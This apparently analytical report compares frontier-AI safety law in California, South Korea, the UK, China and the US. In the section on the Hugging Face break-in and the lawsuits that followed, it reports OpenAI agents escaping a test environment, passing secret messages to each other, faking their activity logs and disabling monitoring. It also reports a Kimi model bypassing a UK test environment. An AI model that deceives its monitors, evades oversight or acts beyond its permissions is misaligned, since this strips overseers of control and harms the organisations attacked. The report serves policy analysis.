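The original 2025 text of AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law. It also gave the public a way to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Accountants and building inspectors work under comparable registers. Enrolment proves little about an auditor's skill, but it lets the state identify auditors who repeatedly approve unsafe systems.

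SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, concerns the organisations that verify AI systems. Its first version would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification would have been voluntary, unlike the requirement in Illinois. Companies would have sought it for this protection, and their fees would have paid for a profession of verifiers that barely exists.

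The defence was also the main danger in that design. Certifying bodies would have competed for developers' business, and a developer would have preferred the one with the easiest test. Credit-rating agencies faced the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The state could have withdrawn its approval from a lax body, but identifying one would have required much of the expertise that officials were trying to obtain from outside.

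Both original texts addressed the supply of auditors, but neither required frontier developers to hire them, and SB 53 still creates no demand for them. Ziosi and colleagues likewise conclude that California needs a stronger evaluation system and better information about serious incidents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting duty, but the duty did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

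The definition explains why. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

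Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth is less clear than the state's answer implies. METR, a research group that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, but the law excludes deception only where the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability. According to KQED, the models had been told to hack but had not been told to leave the test environment.

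METR published its findings in late August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, so his answer could not have considered them. The office could still argue that the deception did not show a *materially* greater risk of catastrophe. That standard has no numerical threshold, and the developer is the first to decide whether its own incident meets it.

Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill's text supports him. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. A duty to report would not by itself have stopped the attack, which was over within days. The stronger argument for SB 1047 is that its annual audits might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment beforehand. METR and Redwood Research investigated only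 because OpenAI invited them. They agreed to examine only 18 days and not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

At the August hearing Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. That is hard for outsiders to settle because the reports are secret. They can check that a framework exists, but not whether a company has filed its internal risk summaries or concealed an incident.

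On 21 August, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal closely matches the Hugging Face break-in. However, OpenAI did not ask in its published wording for developers to have to tell the state what the monitoring finds.

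OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the new proposal might also protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. If legislators limited the amendment to large developers, though, most smaller rivals would be unaffected.

Newsom also signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that required one. In early September, Wiener, Bores and Didech, who between them wrote all three state laws, asked the leading developers to negotiate a voluntary pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. The three said AI would probably advance faster than governments act.

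### The attorney general's lawsuit

Without waiting for stronger AI laws, a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that it might have violated existing state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. They cited press reports that an agent had left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Fifteen states joined the effort, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026).

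California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the inquiry extended beyond Hugging Face to other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)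 points out that these are the company's own reports of misbehaviour, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

IBTimes UK describes two claims, neither of them under SB 53. One relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other is for public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

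The older laws carry smaller fines than SB 53 but offer stronger remedies. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But Bonta is also asking the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state needs a court order to make a developer test its models differently, and general business law offers a clearer route to one than SB 53, whose own sanction is a fine.

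OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His point about other laboratories has some merit, because Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models. But it is a weak legal defence, because a practice can be unfair or dangerous even when a whole industry follows it.

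Nuisance may be the harder claim to win. OpenAI can argue that it harmed a few identifiable organisations, not the public, and that the risk of future attacks is too speculative. The claim of misleading statements is more conventional, and SB 53 may indirectly help the state. The law required OpenAI to publish a framework describing how it manages the risks of models it uses internally, and Bonta's lawyers can compare that description with what happened in July.

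## South Korea and the United Kingdom after the 2024 Seoul summit

Companies had promised to write safety frameworks well before California, New York and Illinois made them compulsory. In May 2024 the South Korean and British governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. South Korea has since put similar duties into law. The British government promised binding rules but had not introduced a bill on frontier models by early December 2026.

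### What the companies promised

The first sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025.

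In the framework, a company would explain how it assesses the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, give specific examples, and describe how it would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or release it. The 2023 White House commitments included testing but no such condition on release.

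The companies kept a good deal of freedom. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and can change its approach if it publicly explains why. The text also defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the leaders could argue that the promise covers none of its models.

Under the commitments, companies may withhold sensitive details from the public but should still share them with trusted parties, including the government of the country where they are headquartered. For Naver and Samsung, that is the South Korean government. None of the sixteen signatories is headquartered in Britain, so the British government gained no special claim to this information, although it had helped to launch the commitments.

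The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### How many met the deadline

Six of the sixteen companies had fully met the commitments when the deadline passed, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, took these figures from the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a set of report cards in which the Midas Project, a campaign group, compared each company's published policy with the components of the commitments. The Midas Project (2025) named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the majority that missed at least one component.

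A simpler method is to count the companies that published any framework. By mid-March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed documents from ten of the original sixteen. The two methods give different results for companies such as Meta and xAI, whose frameworks METR lists but the Midas Project found incomplete. The Midas Project's tracker involves more judgement, so a stricter or more lenient reader could put a company in a different group.

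The total had barely changed by the end of the year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks that December, but two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original sixteen. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were missing from the list. Some of them may have considered their models too weak to count as frontier AI, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether that was a valid excuse.

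### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after the summit. The act and its enforcement decree, which supplies the details, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Its safety duties for frontier AI were the first in a national law. Officials called them a world first, according to Jie (2026), *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, but the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 had taken effect three weeks earlier.

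The act regulates three kinds of AI. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and operators of "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields have separate duties. Only the rules for "high-performance" AI resemble the Seoul commitments.

The Ministry of Science and ICT set the threshold for high-performance AI at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute, according to Cooley (2026). This is ten times the EU's threshold and about the same as California's. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion active parameters to reach it, if training compute is estimated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens.

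Besides meeting the compute threshold, a system must use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Some existing models probably meet the threshold, since CSIS places GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶ FLOP. It is less certain that any model meets all three conditions, because the other two leave room for judgement.

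According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an operator of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must also submit the results, a requirement that the law firm Baker Botts says the ministry set out in a draft notice on safety. If a covered model began to help users break into computer networks, for example, its operator would need a process for detecting and responding to this, and a record to submit to the ministry.

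The law firms' accounts of these duties mention no equivalent of the Seoul promises to publish a framework and to withhold a model whose risks are intolerable. If those accounts are right, the public may learn less than it would from a voluntary framework, although the ministry learns more.

Foreign developers are covered if their conduct affects the Korean market. One with no office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it is large enough, which gives the ministry someone within reach to deal with. Under the draft decree, as Mondaq describes it, any one of three figures was enough:

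- total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million);
- annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $7.5 million);
- an average of one million daily users in South Korea over three months.

These figures probably remained in the final decree, because MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reports that the government said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted.

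The minister can inspect companies and order them to correct a violation or suspend the conduct. The maximum fine is reportedly 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. That is about a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation, and 0.3% of the AI revenue at which a foreign company needs a representative. A suspension order could therefore cost a developer far more than a fine.

The ministry reportedly plans to impose no fines for at least a year, until January 2027 or later. The draft decree of September 2025 had raised the possibility of a grace period to limit confusion and the burden on companies, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The EU's duties on general-purpose models likewise carried no fines for the first year.

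Industry groups criticised the act, though not mainly for its frontier rules. CCIA (2025), which represents technology companies, listed transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments among its serious concerns. The think tank report *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (ITIF, 2025) did criticise the compute threshold as blunt, and said the act should judge how systems perform instead of requiring so much reporting. The other two conditions for high-performance AI make the threshold less blunt, but they also make it harder for a developer to know in advance whether the law applies.

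### Britain's promised bill

The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024 with a manifesto commitment on the safety of frontier models. The government set out its legislative plans in that month's King's Speech, saying it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it did not name a bill.

By October 2025 the UK government had not opened a public consultation on the bill. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation had reportedly been delayed until the following year. The witness also expected the bill to be very narrow, because the government had described its subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The government's update on AI policy of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

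British ministers have relied on existing regulators in the meantime. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, but at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They mostly supervise organisations that use AI, so a hospital might be held responsible for a harmful system even if the company that trained the model is not.

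Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave different reasons for delay at Labour's 2026 conference. He said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

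The copyright argument is weak. Breese reports that John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Tech Policy Press the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but no law forbids the developer to train a model. Even a real ban would cover only training in Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. British hospitals, banks and ministries use models trained abroad, and attackers abroad can use such models against them. A law on access to the British market could deal with the models these institutions use, but not with the attacks from abroad.

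Narayan's remark about data centres is more relevant, but it supports a different conclusion. If nobody trains frontier models in Britain, the government can't easily inspect or stop a training run. It could still set conditions for selling the finished model, as the EU does.

### What the AI Security Institute can do

Britain's main instrument is the AI Security Institute, a government body whose scientists test frontier models for dangerous abilities. It can report its findings to the developer, brief ministers and help draft standards. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. The 2026 Budget included a further £120 million for the institute to develop safety standards, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, but the funding alone does not give it new powers.

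Developers work with the institute voluntarily, and it has no statutory power, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out. It can't require a developer to hand over a model or a document. If it found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and the government, but no British regulator could stop the model's release on those grounds.

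Access by agreement also depends on the American government. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By 12 October 2026, after working with developers and the US government, the institute had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British statute would not fully remove this dependence. Parliament could make testing a condition of sale, but a developer that Washington had ordered to refuse testing would probably keep its model out of Britain.

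### The Joint Committee's proposal

On 14 September 2026, a week after the government's update, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill. It wants the bill to place duties on companies that design, develop and use AI, with stricter duties for riskier systems, and to create a single independent regulator that could issue codes and punish violations. High-risk systems might need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). That would be a form of licensing, which none of the American state laws includes.

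According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee's possible prohibitions range from subliminal techniques to developing very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence, with details to follow a public consultation. The proposal is much broader than the bill Labour had promised because it covers discrimination, privacy and automated decisions as well as catastrophic risks, and each subject has its own opponents. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

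Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, also raise a practical objection to the single regulator. They doubt that one body could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. This is a fair criticism of a regulator for every use of AI, but a weaker one of a regulator that supervises a few developers of general-purpose models. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November.

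### Powers through a cybersecurity bill

The government's language became firmer in October. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the plans contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, 2026).

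A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could create a power covering AI incidents, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill mainly concerns essential services such as health, energy and water, which would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

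The amendment may also cover AI developers. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it if it refused. Smith opposes the clause and complains that Parliament had little time to examine it, so hers may be the broadest plausible reading. Even on that reading, the powers would depend on an essential service using the model, so they might not cover a model that a developer is testing internally, as OpenAI was doing before the Hugging Face break-in.

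Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. They would address the institute's weakness more directly than the government's clause would.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build themselves without human control. He promised to pass the cybersecurity bill and, during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, to seek an international "Manchester Compact" that would call for human control, prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes him as asking companies to be transparent, and announces no frontier AI bill. He has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's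 *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

| Part of an obligation | South Korea | United Kingdom, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | AI Basic Act and its decree | No frontier AI law; cybersecurity bill not yet passed |
| Duty-holder | Operators of high-performance AI | None |
| Trigger | 10²⁶ FLOP, advanced technology and significant risk | A developer's agreement to a test |
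| Required act | Manage risks, respond to incidents, submit results | None |
| Supervisor | Ministry of Science and ICT | None; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement |
| Sanction | Orders, and small fines that are reportedly suspended | None |

### Why the outcomes differed

Neither government has given a full explanation, so the reasons that follow are inferences from what each did.

South Korea put its duties for frontier AI into a law whose main purpose was to promote the industry. According to Chambers, the ministry stressed that the decree would put AI development first and limit the burden on companies. Legislators who wanted support for Korean AI had a reason to accept a few safety rules with it, especially if the rules had a high threshold and low fines. The British government planned a separate bill on the most powerful models. It would have offered companies little in return,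 and ministers could postpone it without delaying anything else they wanted.

Britain also had more to lose from a dispute with American developers. It has no large general-purpose developer of its own, as Smith notes, and its institute depends on the American companies' cooperation. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Ministers may fear that a new law would raise Britain's figure towards the EU's. However, the comparison doesn't show that frontier rules cause delays, because Britain's figure was 7% without any such rules.

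Dependence on American models can't fully explain the difference between the two countries, since South Korea uses them too and still requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative. South Korea had domestic developers to consider, but its high threshold probably exempts most of them. Changes in the British government may also have mattered. Burnham became prime minister in 2026, and the department that introduced the cybersecurity bill no longer exists, so new ministers would have had to take up a frontier AI bill.

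## China: recommended standards enforced through registration

Unlike South Korea, which put its duties for frontier AI into a statute, China requires public AI services to register under government rules. A technical committee wrote the test used for registration. The test is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public can't safely ignore it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, data and AI, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other government bodies in July 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert's translation, the measures aim to promote generative AI while safeguarding national security and the public interest. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't cover research, or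 AI that a company uses without offering it to the public, so a developer can test a dangerous model internally without registering it.

Article 17 requires a security assessment of any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which probably includes every popular chatbot. The assessment is a key step in bringing a product to market, according to Mondaq. If a provider breaks the measures and refuses to correct the problem, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

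### The test and its pass marks

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in February 2024 as technical document TC260-003. Under this document, a provider that registers a service should assess the service against the requirements and submit a report.

The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or harm to the country's image. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine.

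The developer first screens its training data, and must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then compiles a bank of 2,000 or more test questions, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The pass marks are as follows:

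| What the developer checks | Minimum random sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
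| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The developer checks the model's answers by hand, with a list of keywords, and with a classification model. The questions the model should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

Because the 90% mark is an average, a model can meet it while failing every question on a single risk. Suppose a developer writes 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 20 on privacy. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten privacy questions, and a model that failed all ten would lose only one percentage point. The refusal test might also miss the problem, because its questions need to cover only political content and discrimination.

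The developer can run the assessment itself or hire an outside body. It marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable, and supplies evidence. It may use a different safeguard if it proves that it has the same effect. If it has tried to meet a provision and failed, it must explain how it will comply later. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal section must sign the report on an in-house assessment. This makes senior people answerable for the results, but the company still designs the tests and judges the results itself.

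The regulator can use the same document to judge the report. A report may conclude that a service meets the requirements fully, partly or not at all. TC260 does not specify which conclusion is good enough for registration and sets no deadline for a decision, which gives the regulator wide discretion. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the industry as subject to a licensing regime, although translators usually call the procedure "filing", which suggests that a company only notifies the authorities.

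TC260-003 also requires companies that build on another company's model to use one that its developer has already registered. A start-up that built a chatbot on an unregistered American model would have to report that it did not meet this requirement.

### Recommended and mandatory standards

Chinese national standards are either mandatory, with the prefix GB, or recommended, with the prefix GB/T. The state only encourages companies to adopt recommended standards. TC260-003 was not a national standard, but its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, is a recommended one that took effect on 1 November 2025.

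The labelling standard GB 45438-2025 is mandatory. Since September 2025 it has required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. A video app that omits the labels breaks the standard, and the regulator can act on that alone. A chatbot that scores 89% on the recommended standard's safety test doesn't break the law, but its developer must complete the assessment under Article 17, and the regulator can treat the low score as a reason not to register the service. The recommended standard is therefore enforced through the registration decision, which a binding rule requires. Europe's harmonised standards also depend on a law for their effect, but a developer there doesn't need approval before release.

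The successor standard's own terms make fewer of the numbers compulsory. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC), keeps the 90% pass mark and the 5% limit for data sources in its main text. It puts the other pass marks and the sizes of the question banks in an appendix "for reference" and drops the rule about using a registered model. The regulator that decides on registrations may still apply these requirements, so their absence from the main text is weak evidence that it has relaxed them.

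### What the safety framework recommends

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns weapons or loss of control. Terrorism and national security are on the list, so a developer might include a question about making a pathogen, but it doesn't have to.

TC260-003 urged providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons. This advice is in chapter four, but the assessment covers only chapters five to eight, so providers could complete the assessment without showing that they had followed the advice. The 2025 standard omits it.

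China's main recommendations on catastrophic risk are in a separate document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which the committee revised in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the revised framework is not binding, but takes it seriously as a guide to future rules because the Cyberspace Administration guided the work and experts from leading laboratories, Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

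The revised framework warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends that developers keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. This could make a model less helpful to an amateur, but developers would also have to stop the model from looking the material up, since the framework mentions retrieval as a way for terrorists to get it.

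On loss of control, the framework recommends that people make the final decision at critical stages and have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the framework also recognises that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2024 version already listed automated cyberattacks among the risks.

The framework is weaker on models whose weights anyone can download. It acknowledges that criminals could use these models to train malicious ones, but its remedy is closer assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. This gap is serious because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

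The revision also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A system's level depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this grading.

Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. They cited as evidence that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards within four months of the first framework, and that some labelling standards were in force by October 2025. But labelling helps the authorities control online content, and their article identifies political content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules. So the speed of the labelling rules is a poor guide to how soon the advice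 on weapons or loss of control will become law.

### What had become binding by late 2026

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* calls China's 2026 texts on agents "guidelines", and neither article mentions a penalty. A duty to improve is hard to enforce without a defined minimum.

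A mandatory standard for agents could define it. Officials had started drafting one by September. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters it would be the world's first such standard. In November officials were also planning wider safety standards and legislation, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) gives no timetable for either.

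The clearest new obligation on the most capable models concerns exports. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. The list would cover the core technology of models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. The Straits Times gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an example of a model with that many parameters. Outsiders can easily check the number of parameters, unlike training compute, once a company publishes a model's weights.

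The list was only a draft, but companies immediately had to register any planned export of these technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions and suggests that the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

The ministry says the export controls will help keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure. They would do so only indirectly, by limiting who abroad can obtain a model, and would not stop a developer from offering an unsafe model in China. The draft also exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports.

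| Risk | Recommendation in the framework | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Controls on content | Tests for registration; mandatory labels |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Keep sensitive data out of training | No specific test for registration |
| Cyberattacks | Guard against misuse | No test of a model's hacking ability for registration |
| Loss of control | Human final decision; circuit breakers | Policy on agents with no known penalty; mandatory standard in preparation |

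### Compliance and the public record

There is some evidence that the authorities punish violations of the content rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration sanctioned apps over labelling that year, including the video editor Jianying and Jimeng AI. Mills also reports a third version of the safety framework that September, covering agents and open-source models. Both claims come from a small news site and need confirmation from the regulator.

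Most of the evidence on frontier safety comes from the companies. DeepSeek says it tests its models for dangerous behaviour throughout development, and advises users to restrict what agents can do and to approve significant actions themselves. Alibaba and Tencent have published safety principles or frameworks, according to Mint. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was one of the Seoul signatories missing from METR's list of frameworks.

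Outside tests have found problems that the content rules might miss. Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. The Standard reports that researchers also said Kimi K3 had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. These findings don't prove that Moonshot broke Chinese law, because the registration test allows some harmful answers and doesn't measure whether a model can escape.

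Developers helped write the rules. Alibaba and Baidu worked on both versions of the test, and DeepSeek joined for the second. This probably made the requirements more practical, but it also gave companies a chance to keep them easy to meet. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated both versions, doubts that the stricter parts of the second can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

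Even the text of a standard can be hard to obtain. China issued its final standard on training data safety in April 2025, but CSET had not seen a public copy when it published its translation of the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (SAMR and SAC). Developers don't have to publish their assessment reports under either version of the registration test. An outsider who sees a chatbot on the market can't tell whether it scored 90% or 99%, or whether anyone tested whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

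## From the 2025 US AI Action Plan to the 2026 White House Accord

In the United States, a developer can offer a chatbot to the public without registering it with any federal agency. President Trump has kept it that way and prefers voluntary arrangements. Between July 2025 and December 2026, his administration published an action plan, signed testing agreements, set up a voluntary review of unreleased models, and persuaded six companies to sign an accord on internal controls. Some of these measures could still become enforceable through government contracts and grants or through the law against deceiving consumers.

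### What the Action Plan recommends

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 100 directions to federal agencies, and officials expected to carry them out within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Most of them aim to remove regulation, build data centres or sell American AI abroad. The table lists the plan's main recommendations on safety and security, based on the text in AGORA.

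| Recommendation | Lead bodies | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | CAISI | Partnership with developers |
| Protect AI companies from hackers and insider threats | Defense and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, intelligence agencies | Collaboration with developers |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | None named | Condition on federal research funding |
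| Prepare for AI incidents | NIST, including CAISI | Standards written with industry; revised federal playbooks |
| Share warnings about AI security threats | Homeland Security department | A new information-sharing centre |
| Secure data centres for military and intelligence use | Defense department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | Technical standards |
| Study how models work and how to control them | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Research programme |

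DNA screening is the only one of these measures that would directly compel anyone outside the government to act. The others rely on cooperation or change how agencies work. For example, the revised incident playbooks would have federal information-security chiefs consult their agencies' AI officials. The playbooks would not require developers to report anything, whereas California's SB 53 requires them to report the most serious incidents.

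The plan also encourages developers to publish model weights but leaves the decision to them. Seventeen months earlier, Gladstone had urged the government to consider outlawing publication of the most powerful models' weights. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed the section on testing but warned that the plan's value would depend on how executive orders and agencies implemented it.

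### Conditions on grants and contracts

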